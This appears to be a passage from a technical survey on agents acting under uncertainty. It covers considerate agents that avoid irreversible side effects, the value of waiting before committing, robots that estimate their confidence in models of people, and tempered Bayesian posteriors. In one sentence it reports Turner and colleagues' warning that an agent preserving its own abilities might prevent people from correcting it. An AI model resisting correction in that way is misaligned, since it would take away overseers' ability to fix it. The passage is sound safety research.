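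They tested several such distributions in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast, but pasta requires the flour itself. None of these steps is reversible. In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. The robot kept the flour in case Alice wanted pasta when its distribution allowed for both strong preferences being mistaken. It made dough when its distribution relied on what the sources agreed on, since following either source would lead it to make something from dough. Each choice is right under one reading of the evidence, but if Alice does want cake or toast, a robot using the broader distribution makes her neither.

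Krasheninnikov and colleagues reduce this drawback by changing when the robot hedges. Many methods penalise a whole plan if it would close off options. Theirs applies the penalty only when the robot picks its next action, so the robot can start on a plan and stop just before the step that would close them off. If one source favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make the dough and then pause. Their two methods were the least likely to let one source overwhelm the other, though the robot sometimes did nothing.

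The designer must also choose how heavily to weight such a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

Under the worst-case rule, the size of p doesn't matter unless it is exactly zero. The bystander's worst outcome is −33 if the key is back and −123 if it is gone, so the agent returns the key whether it has made twelve observations or twelve thousand. Bayes' rule never reduces p to zero for a goal whose prior and likelihoods are above zero, but a program might, by rounding or by dropping unlikely goals to save time. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier recogniser would reduce it to zero after a single detour.

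The rule's weakness is that the most absurd goal on the list controls the decision. If the agent gives a probability of one in a billion to a bystander who would lose 1,000 points with the key anywhere inside, the worst outcome of returning the key is −1,000, so the agent takes it away. A hopeless goal, in which a bystander loses 1,000 points whatever the agent does, also makes the worst case the same either way, so the agent avoids the extra step. The designer has to decide which goals to leave off the list, which is the same as giving them a probability of zero.

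Loss avoidance doesn't help with the key, because it still multiplies the bystander's loss by p, so the threshold is still 1/90. It does prevent unwanted help, because the agent gets no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. But it also prevents useful help when the agent has guessed correctly. In one of the kitchen tests in the published *Be Considerate*, the agent spends one step turning on the oven and saves the next cook two steps. Under loss avoidance, it would leave the oven off.

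### Waiting before an irreversible step

The considerate agent could also stay inside with the key until it sees what the bystander does. In Craft World this makes little sense, because waiting one step carries the same penalty as returning the key. Waiting makes more sense when preserving the option carries a large penalty and the agent expects to learn something soon.

Economists worked out the value of such delays for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, helped introduce quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible decision. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it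 later is worth 140 in either case. At even odds, waiting and then choosing the better course is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing now to keep the forest forever.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

value of waiting = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, and E is the average over what the owner might learn. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, but Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the owner expects to learn by waiting.

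A variation on the key example shows the difficulty this creates for an overconfident agent. Suppose the place for the key is 20 steps out of the way, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the bystander needs it. The agent would lose 18 points on average by leaving with the key and 20 by returning it. If it first found out whether she needed the key, it would have to make the trip only one time in five and would lose 4 points on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 14 steps of waiting, which the agent uses up even if it turns out that she doesn't need the key.

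But after the twelve observations, the agent puts the chance at 0.8%. Leaving then has an expected loss of 0.7 points. Finding out first would reduce this to 0.15, but the agent will not wait even one step for that reduction. Because it is almost certain, it expects to learn almost nothing by waiting, so it sees little value in the delay that its overconfidence makes necessary. Requiring the agent to wait or ask before any irreversible action avoids this problem, but delays the agent every time, even when it was right.

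How long to wait is a separate question. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent that chooses between a known reward and one whose value it learns from noisy measurements. Delay is often the best policy in their simulations, especially when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting is cheap. If the clarity of a measurement depends on where the agent stands, it often pays to move to a better viewpoint before choosing. They also prove that after j measurements, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

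σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the typical size of the measurement error. With σ at 10, the limit is 2.8 after the first measurement and 0.9 after the fourth. If each measurement costs 1 point and collecting either reward costs nothing, the agent should stop after four at the latest. The formula assumes that every measurement has its own independent error. An agent that treats twelve steps of one walk as twelve measurements would stop watching too soon.

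An agent can also lose opportunities by waiting. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study problems in which information improves while some choices expire. They prove that if the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, an agent can put off every choice that will still be available later and consider only those about to expire. The considerate agent's last chance to put the key back is at the door.

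Liu and colleagues tested the principle on simulated stock orders. A cheap supplier stops taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrives, while a more expensive one stays open. A learning program that had to wait for the update before placing the expensive orders earned 132.5 points more than one that could place them at any time. When late orders carried a surcharge of more than about 0.54 per unit, it was better to place some of them early. In these tests, the company that placed the orders bore the costs of delay, but a considerate agent that holds on to a key while it gathers information may also delay the person who needs it.

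An agent may even wait forever. The three rewards in *Be Considerate* count the effect on others only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects to be penalized for that effect can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-value reward if every step has a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount the future, and it can always finish.

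### Acting before the true goal is known

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses what an agent should do while it waits to learn its goal. In the paper's model, a person knows the true goal and reveals it later. Until then, the agent has only a probability for each possible goal and can do nothing to learn the true one sooner. Once it knows the goal, it pursues that goal as well as it can.

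They prove that the agent's expected reward is the sum of two terms. One is the reward it collects before the goal is revealed, averaged over the possible goals. The other is its ability to achieve those goals from wherever it is when it finds out, again averaged. If the chance of finding out is the same number q at every step, the best policy before the revelation is the one that maximises

(1 − q) × R̄(s) + q × V̄(s)

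in each state s, with future steps discounted more heavily as q rises. R̄(s) is the average immediate reward over the possible goals. V̄(s) is the average of the best total reward the agent could still achieve for each goal if it learned the goal in that state.

The value of keeping options open is therefore weighted by the probability that the agent will be able to use them. An agent that will never learn the true goal can do no better than maximise the average reward. In the example with the 20-step detour and a 20% chance that the bystander needs the key, suppose the agent has a probability q of finding out at each step whether the bystander needs it. Waiting then takes 1/q steps on average and is worth at most 14 steps, so the agent should wait only if q is above 1/14.

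Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small gridworlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target can push a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck. In the other, the agent can bump into a person walking back and forth. They compared an agent whose only goal was to reach the target with one that was also penalized for changing its own ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. After ten steps, they revealed a new goal and calculated how well each agent could do from there.

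Across 1,000 random goals, the cautious agent did better 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in the pedestrian world. When the true goal was to reach the target without causing the side effect, the cautious agent led by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the pedestrian world. When the goal was the exact opposite, so that the side effect was desirable, it lost by only 2 and 20 points, respectively.

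The options in this model are the agent's own. This works if the agent will later have to carry out the revealed goal, but it can leave bystanders worse off. An agent with the key in its pocket keeps all its own options, but nobody else can use the key. Turner and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an agent preserving its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it. They also acknowledge that the probabilities of the possible goals are hard to specify in practice. A later section examines methods that try to preserve options without inferring goals.

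### Where the probabilities come from

The considerate rewards also need these probabilities. In the 2021 version, Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution over other people's values. They suggest that an agent could observe its environment, run simulations or ask many people. They warn that if the distribution is wrong, designers may believe a policy protects others when it doesn't. The published version adds that the resulting behaviour could be harmful.

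In one of its kitchen tests, an agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook is allergic to them. The considerate agent knows about the allergy and spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen. A comparison agent, based on an earlier method, considers the same future task but assumes that the next cook is just like itself, so it spends only one step on ordinary cleaning, and the next cook can't use the kitchen.

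In the example of the leaking truck, researchers wrote the animals' possible goals by hand. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that future systems could learn such goals from data. Learning them this way would bring back the errors of goal inference, since the data would mostly be about what people do.

Alamdari and colleagues (2024) concentrate on how to combine different people's interests. One proposal gives larger caring coefficients to people or groups with lower expected returns. Another uses a voting method to combine the values of a group's members into a single value function. Both could make the agent fairer to people whose needs it has recognised. But if the agent has wrongly concluded that someone doesn't need the key, it will expect her to do well without it, and the first proposal will give her too little weight.

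## Robots that estimate how well their model explains a person

When an agent's model of a person is wrong, the person often keeps doing things that the model rated as improbable. Roboticists have built robots that watch for this pattern and become less certain when it appears.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small four-rotor drone that has to cross a room to its target while staying out of the way of a person walking there. It expects her to walk straight to a destination it knows, at about one metre per second, and it predicts her steps with the exp(βQ) rule. The predictions fail if she walks around something the drone can't see or heads for a place it doesn't know about.

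Fisac and colleagues have the drone estimate β during the flight, and they interpret β as the drone's confidence in its model of the person rather than as the person's rationality. Someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but a drone that can't see the puddle will predict her path badly, so it should use a low β until she is past it.

### Updating confidence during a walk

The drone holds a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spread over a logarithmic scale. After each movement it applies Bayes' rule:

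new b(β) ∝ P(movement | position, goal, β) × b(β)

Suppose the robot in the corridor knows that the woman is going to the kitchen. It considers only two values of β, 0.05 and 2, and starts by treating them as equally likely. A step toward the kitchen has a probability of 52% if β is 0.05 and 98% if β is 2. After three such steps, the higher value has a probability of 87%. Then she takes one step back, which has a probability of 48% under the lower value and 1.8% under the higher one. The probability of the higher value drops to 20%, and the robot's estimate of the chance that her next step will be toward the kitchen falls from 92% to 62%.

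A long run of expected steps would slow this reaction. After twenty steps toward the kitchen, the woman would have to take four steps back before the lower value became more probable. Fisac and colleagues avoid the delay by moving the belief slightly toward equal probabilities between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. If the robot in the corridor moves its belief a tenth of the way each time, a single step back is enough. Confidence can also recover quickly once the person behaves as expected again, whereas in Masters and Sardina's formula early wasted steps lower it permanently.

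The drone predicts where the person will be at each future moment by averaging over values of β. The predictions form a narrow band leading to her destination when β is high and spread out in every direction when it is low. The drone adds a margin for its own flying errors and rejects any point on a planned path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Wider predictions put more of the room above 1%, so the drone keeps farther from places an unpredictable person might reach.

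The 1% limit applies to the riskiest moment of a flight, not the whole flight. A flight with ten moments of 0.9% risk each would pass, although the combined risk would be 8.6% if those risks were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation tends to underestimate risk. They argue that the risks at successive moments overlap, because a person moves continuously, and that the drone keeps replanning as new observations arrive. The drone can keep replanning because few of its actions are final, but an agent that has left with the only key cannot undo its mistake this way.

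If the drone doesn't know which of several destinations the person has in mind, it can hold a joint belief over destinations and β. When the person walks directly to a listed destination, the drone assigns more probability to that destination combined with a high β. When the person paces while on the phone, it assigns more probability to low values of β for every destination.

### Tests with recorded walks

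Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the drone that inferred β with two others that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 (very low confidence) and one at 10 (very high). There were three situations:

| Situation | Distance from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known destination | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three drones |
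| Detour around a coffee spill that the drone can't see | Inferring β kept the drone farther away | Inferring β was fastest |
| Walk to two listed destinations, then to an unlisted one | Similar for all three drones | Inferring β was several seconds faster |

For the unlisted destination, inferring β made the drone faster, but it came about as close to the person as the other two drones did. Fisac and colleagues conclude that their method makes flights safer and more efficient when there are unseen obstacles or unlisted goals, but their measurements support the safety claim only for the spill.

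The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how a well-chosen value in between would have performed.

The method can also correct a neural network's predictions. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a self-driving car that crosses an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way, while another driver runs the stop sign. The network predicted that the other driver would wait, because the cars around that driver were waiting. When the self-driving car tracked its confidence in the network, that confidence dropped as soon as the other car moved. The self-driving car detected a possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away. Without the confidence estimate, it detected the danger at 5.83 metres, with 0.3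 seconds left, and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

A confidence estimate can also make a robot more certain of its predictions. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) added a five-level confidence estimate to a network that predicts the movements of cars on German motorways. The accuracy of its predictions two seconds ahead rose from 30.5% to 38.6% for cars changing lanes, and from 45.4% to 52.8% for cars staying in lane. In the examples they plotted, the estimate settled on the highest level, so much of the gain seems to have come from narrowing predictions that had been too spread out. In a simulated near miss, adding the confidence estimate lowered the peak estimated probability of a collision from 16% to 3%. In a simulated crash, it raised the probability estimated 2.6 seconds before impact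 from 10% to 20%.

### Whether any of the hypotheses is right

A robot can track its uncertainty carefully and still miss that all its hypotheses are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) make this the central point of *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Existing methods treat what a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, but do not consider that all of them might be wrong.

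Suppose the woman in the warehouse is walking to a door, but the robot's list contains only shelves A and B, at even odds. Each of her first five steps has a probability of 10% if she wants A and 2% if she wants B. Each step multiplies the odds of A by 5, so after five steps the robot assigns A a probability of 99.97%. But A explains her steps worse than random movement does. Someone choosing at random among four directions would take each of these steps with a probability of 25%, so random movement is about 98 times as likely as A to produce all five.

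*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates overconfident goal inference in a simulated robot arm that shares control with its user. The researchers moved the arm along the best path to a place that wasn't one of its two listed goals. The probability of one listed goal quickly went to 1, although neither goal explained the movement. A robot that took more control as this probability rose would have pulled the arm toward the wrong place.

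Bobu and colleagues instead use a joint belief over hypotheses and β, as the quadcopter does for destinations:

new b(g, β) ∝ P(behaviour | g, β) × b(g, β)

If no goal fits, low values of β gain probability for all of them, and this makes the robot less certain about the goals as well. At β = 0 a person acts at random, so the behaviour has the same probability c whatever the goal. Bayes' rule then gives

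P(g | behaviour, β = 0) = c × P(g) / Σ c × P(g′) = P(g)

The sum runs over all the listed goals g′. The c cancels out, so the posterior equals the prior. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with even odds between β = 0 and the value it normally uses. After the woman's five steps, it gives β = 0 a probability of 99.5%, and shelf A a probability of 50.3% instead of 99.97%.

In experiments by Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm with seven joints carries a cup from a shelf to a table that has a laptop on it. Each hypothesis about how the person wants the task done is a combination of weights on three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. When learning from demonstrations, the robot compares 19 combinations, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the combinations have the same overall size, because β can be compared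 between hypotheses only if their weights are on the same scale.

### What to do when nothing fits

Suppose a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. Bobu and colleagues describe several ways to respond. For tasks that the person and the robot carry out together, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification whenever the most probable β is below a threshold for every hypothesis. A robot that works alone and only occasionally receives a correction can instead ignore the push and carry on.

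The robot can also plan for the lowest average cost over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the robot is certain that β is 0, the posterior equals the prior, and it acts as if it had ignored the push. If one hypothesis explains the push perfectly and the others don't, the robot switches to that one. Between these extremes, it adjusts its behaviour partway, so a badly chosen threshold can't make it discard a useful correction. A variation also multiplies each hypothesis's cost by β, which gives priority to the parts of the task that the robot is most sure about.

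Ignoring and averaging limit the damage, but neither adds the missing hypothesis. Asking can, if the robot is able to learn from the answer. Zurek and colleagues built a robot that first returns control to the user and then learns the new task from demonstrations. It estimates a separate β for each goal:

β = t × k / (2 × (λ + waste))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions the arm can move in, and λ is a constant the designer chooses. Waste is the extra cost of the user's path compared with the best path to that goal, assuming the user continues as efficiently as possible from here. Dividing by the waste resembles Masters and Sardina's adjustment, but the t accounts for people making more small errors in a longer movement.

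The robot finds the most likely goal and contributes a share of 1 − 1/β to the movement, or nothing if β is 1 or less. With t = 20, k = 2 and λ = 1, a waste of 1 gives a β of 10, so the robot contributes 90% of the movement. A waste of 19 gives a β of 1, so the user has full control.

Eleven people tried this on the simulated arm. Two of their tasks, reaching a new place and pouring out a cup, were not on the robot's list. A comparison system that kept β at 1 took over as the arm neared the goal it had predicted. With the confidence estimate, users followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) than with the comparison system. They did about as well as with no assistance, as one would expect when the robot has handed back control. At first, the users rated the robot's help on the two new tasks as poor. They then gave five demonstrations of each task,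 and once the robot had learned from these, it made pouring easier and more accurate than working unaided.

### When the prior is too narrow

In all these experiments on robot arms, the person is steering, teaching or correcting the robot, whereas a bystander is just going about her day. If a considerate agent ignores any of her behaviour that it can't explain, it has only its earlier assumptions about her to rely on.

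With the shared key in Craft World, the agent's action depends on its initial estimate of the chance that the bystander needs the key. If it started at 50%, it would go back to that estimate and return the key. If it started at 0.5%, it would again be below the 1.1% threshold and would leave with the key.

Returning to the prior doesn't reliably protect a goal that isn't on the list. The robot in the corridor began with 60% for the shelf and 40% for tea. If the woman's behaviour fitted neither, it would return to a 60% chance that she needed the screwdriver. This would protect her, but only because the shelf happens to need the same tool as her real goal. If the list had contained only tea and reading, the robot would have assigned zero probability to her needing the screwdriver and could still have locked it away.

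So the low β has to affect the decision directly. A designer could, for example, forbid the robot from taking irreversible actions while β is low for every goal, regardless of the goal posterior. This would protect the woman even if the robot never worked out what she wanted. It would also block useful actions around anyone whose movements are merely erratic.

### Tests on the robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested how well a low β reveals a missing hypothesis. Twelve people guided the arm by hand from the shelf to the table. In the first task, they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the features in the robot's model. Ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all twelve, it still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about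 100 for one of the best demonstrations alone.

Next, the participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. Its belief stayed spread across all 19 combinations of weights, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Combining the twelve demonstrations moved even more probability to those values, which means the robot became more confident that its model explained the participants' behavior poorly.

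Learning from a push is harder, because a push contains much less information than a demonstration and the robot has to respond almost at once. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, ‖u‖ is its strength, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way. The push has k dimensions, and λ is the weight the robot assumes people give to effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. A mostly sideways push may also bring the cup slightly nearer the table, but a much gentler downward push would have done the same, so β is low. This suggests that the person cared about something other than the cup's distance from the table.

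Another twelve people each corrected the arm while it followed a fixed path. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the model didn't include that feature, the pushes still noticeably changed the values of the features it did include. A robot that learned from every push would therefore have learned preferences the people didn't have.

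The researchers then ran a user study with a third group of twelve people, in which the robot learned during the task. In some tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Each participant worked with a robot that learned from every push at a fixed β and with one that estimated β and learned less from pushes it couldn't explain.

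When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, so estimating β did no detectable harm. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but not that the robot completed the task or understood them better. This fits the method, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still can't take the angle into account.

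### When a wrong goal fits well enough

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a wrong hypothesis may explain the input fairly well, so the robot treats the remaining mismatch as ordinary human noise. They demonstrated this by moving the participants to a different starting position and asking them again to keep the cup away from their bodies. From there, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. For one of these paths, the robot inferred with a high β that the person was protecting the laptop.

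The woman who goes to the kitchen to tighten a cupboard handle creates the same problem, since her walk also fits making tea. Suppose the robot has the original priors for the shelf and tea and initially considers β values of 0.05 and 2 equally likely. After five steps, it gives tea a probability of 96% and the higher β 92%. After ten steps, the probabilities are 99.9% and 99.7%. The robot is now almost certain, wrongly, that she is going to make tea, and almost certain that its model explains her very well, because it has counted her single decision to walk to the kitchen as ten separate pieces of evidence.

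A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to contain the true goal, but it can also make misspecification harder to detect because it is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits the data. Bobu and colleagues argue that only more, and more varied, data can help, because one wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain everything a person does. In the laptop example, the robot's confidence was lower when it used all twelve demonstrations, since some of the paths went close to the laptop. A teacher can provide that many varied demonstrations, but a robot may see a bystander cross the room only once.

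A low β can also be a false alarm. In another test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature that added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. The best path by that measure went straight down and then along the tabletop, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy to the robot and did not clearly identify the right weights, though all twelve together did. Zurek and colleagues likewise warn that a very clumsy user with a familiar goal could seem to be attempting a new one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong assumption about how people act, but either would be a reason for an agent to wait before doing something irreversible.

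### The approach in 2026

A robot that uses a single β for everything a person does can't tell which part of the person's behaviour it has failed to understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore gives each feature its own β. When someone shows a robot how to carry coffee, the features they pay attention to, such as the cup's tilt, vary little between demonstrations. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot, they may not care about it, or they may have been too busy with the cup to control it. The robot can't tell which explanation is right from the demonstrations, because a weight of zero and a β of zero predict the same behaviour. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

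Their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with easier questions. The robot first resets its beliefs about the weights of the poorly taught features to a flat distribution, while keeping what it learned about the others. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which one they prefer. It chooses the questions from which it expects to learn most, and these tend to be about the features it has reset. In simulations, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

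Resetting one feature to a flat distribution is more selective than returning the whole belief to the prior, and it leaves the robot uncommitted about that feature. But both papers assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about the cup's angle if the angle isn't on the list.

Computing time was a major obstacle for robots that move among people. Earlier demonstrations with real robots involved no more than two people, and the robots moved slowly because the predictions took so long. Lu and colleagues removed much of this obstacle by running the joint inference over goals and β on a graphics processor. Their program makes 8,192 copies of a person, gives each copy a goal and a β drawn from the current belief, and simulates all the copies at once. It can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second, which is up to 300 times as fast as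 a plain Python version and about 29 times as fast as a compiled version, both running on an ordinary processor.

The system was tested on a real robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With five people and 21 possible destinations, it updated its predictions 11 times a second, slightly more often than the robot planned its path. The robot moved at 0.7 metres per second on average.

At first the robot was far too cautious around several people, because their predicted positions covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having the program assume that people standing still would not suddenly move fast. They also reset the robot's belief about a person's goal and β whenever that person left a destination, whereas the quadcopter discounted old evidence gradually. The planner penalised positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, a much looser limit than the quadcopter's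 1%.

Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining near misses to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't represent, and some predicted paths went through obstacles. Faster computation lets the robot notice sooner that a person is not behaving as predicted, but it doesn't add destinations to the list. The robot still won't notice that someone is walking to an unlisted destination for as long as her path also fits a listed one.

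## Tempered posteriors and calibration in a misspecified regression

A robot that estimates β becomes less confident when its model fits badly, but not when it counts one decision to walk to the kitchen as ten pieces of evidence. A blunter remedy from statistics is to give all the evidence less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tried this on regression, the standard way of predicting one quantity from several others. They built a case in which ordinary Bayesian inference fails badly even though the model is wrong only about the noise.

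### Data that look too easy

In their main experiment, each simulated data point has 50 random predictors and an outcome. The outcome is one tenth of the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise, and the other 46 have no effect. The inference program isn't given this information. It compares models that use none of the predictors, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance at every point.

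In the control runs, this assumption is true. In the other runs, the computer tosses a fair coin for each point. On heads, it generates the point as before but with twice the noise variance. On tails, it sets all the predictors and the outcome to zero. The average noise variance is the same as in the control runs. The zero points look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the program is supposed to find.

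In the control runs, the posterior soon favours the model with four predictors. With the zero points included, it shifts to models with more and more predictors as data accumulate. Over the first 100 points, its squared prediction error averages about three times that of the best model, and its predictions are less accurate than it implies. It eventually recovers, but much later with 100 available predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that with unlimited predictors it would never recover.

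The trouble arises because the program predicts with an average over many models, weighted by the posterior. Half the data are zero points, where this average is correct and very confident. It predicts worse elsewhere, but it loses less there than it gains at the zero points. Until about the hundredth point, the average assigns more probability to the outcomes than the best single model does, even though the models in it are poor.

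Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and they leave open whether real data behave this way. When the easy points vary slightly around zero, the same problems appear but are smaller.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their remedy is the tempered posterior:

P_w(g | y) = π(g) × p(y | g)^w / Σ π(g′) × p(y | g′)^w

Here y is the data, π(g) is the prior of hypothesis g, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. In the regression, g is a model with its coefficients and noise level, and for a considerate agent, g is a bystander's goal. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at w = 0 the agent keeps its prior whatever it sees. At w = 0.5, two observations count as much as one does at w = 1.

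Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give a reason for using this formula when the model is known to be wrong. They treat the choice of a belief as a decision. An agent that could adopt any set of probabilities q(g) should choose the one that minimises

w × Σ q(g) × (−log p(y | g)) + Σ q(g) × log(q(g) / π(g))

The first sum measures how badly the favoured hypotheses fit the data. The second measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The tempered posterior is the belief that minimizes the total, so w sets how much fit counts relative to distance from the prior. This argument holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. Bissiri and colleagues also prove that the agent has to measure distance this way if it is to reach the same belief whether the data arrive together or one at a time.

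An agent that doubts its likelihood still needs a value for w. One of their suggestions is to imagine a particular set of data, decide how far it should shift the odds between two hypotheses, and choose w to match. For example, a designer who thinks the woman's five steps down the corridor should count as one would set w to 0.2. The robot would then give tea a probability of 64% instead of 99%.

### How SafeBayes chooses the power

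Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses w from the data. It tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and scores how badly that posterior predicts the next point. It then picks the value with the lowest total score.

The usual Bayesian score for the next point is

−log(average of p(next point | g))

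where the average is weighted by the current posterior. SafeBayes reverses the order of the two operations:

average of (−log p(next point | g))

Suppose two models have equal weight, and one gives the next outcome a probability of 90% while the other gives it 10%. The usual score uses their average probability, so it is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The SafeBayes score is the average of the models' separate scores, 0.11 and 2.30, which is 1.20. A mixture of poor models can therefore do well on the usual score but not on the SafeBayes score. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose w by the usual score, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

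With the zero points included, SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference and soon settled on four predictors. It needed about twice as many points as in the control runs to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable because half the points carry almost no information. Having 100 predictors to choose from hardly affected it. It did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior in the control runs. These results are averages over 30 runs.

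In a second experiment the program always used all 50 predictors, and SafeBayes predicted better than ordinary inference even when the model was correct. The likelihood was right, but the prior implied much larger coefficients than the true ones. When the researchers drew the true coefficients from the prior, ordinary inference did at least as well as SafeBayes.

### Why a fixed power only delays false certainty

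A fixed w can fail when every hypothesis is wrong. The following example is not from any of these papers. A coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Tempering multiplies that surplus by w.

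After n tosses, a fair coin has a surplus of at least √n heads or tails about one time in three. √n is about 32 for 1,000 tosses and about 316 for 100,000. The table shows the probability the agent gives to the favoured hypothesis at these surpluses.

| Tosses | Surplus | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 50/(50 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 99.9998% | 79% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 316 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.9997% | 52% |

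A w of 0.1 turns near-certainty into a moderate preference at 1,000 tosses, but the certainty is back at 100,000. This happens because, in Bissiri and colleagues' trade-off, becoming certain of a hypothesis with a prior of 50% moves the belief a distance of ln 2, or 0.69, however much data there is, while the difference in fit has no limit. Multiplied by w, that difference is 1.3 after 1,000 tosses and 12.8 after 100,000.

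The delay is long for the coin because heads and tails mostly cancel out. The agent needs a surplus ten times as large, which typically takes 100 times as many tosses. Steps toward a kitchen all point the same way, so for the robot in the corridor, a w of 0.1 only postpones 99% certainty from the fifth step to the fiftieth.

The last column uses a power that shrinks as data accumulate. It comes from Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. Ordinary inference asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. Miller and Dunson ask how probable it is that a hypothesis would produce data close to what the agent saw, because they assume that something has slightly corrupted the observations. If the size of the corruption is itself uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with rate α, the answer is approximately a tempered posterior with

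w = α / (α + n)

The n observations then count as only nα/(α + n), which is always less than α. For a coin that is close to fair, Miller and Dunson set α to 1/(2ε²), where ε is the shift in the frequency of heads that the agent should tolerate. A fair coin is 0.1 away from both the agent's hypotheses, and an ε of 0.1 gives the α of 50 in the table.

Their own example tests whether a coin is exactly fair or has some unknown bias. They generated tosses with 51% heads and set the tolerance at 0.02. As the number of tosses grew, the ordinary posterior eventually ruled out a fair coin, while the coarsened one continued to favour it. When they raised the frequency of heads to 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also came to favour a bias.

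A shrinking power suits repeated evidence. With α = 1, the robot in the corridor never gives tea more than 64%, the probability it reached after one step under Bayes' rule. But the robot has to keep the total evidence for each goal and apply the new power to all of it at each step, instead of just multiplying in another factor. Someone still has to choose α.

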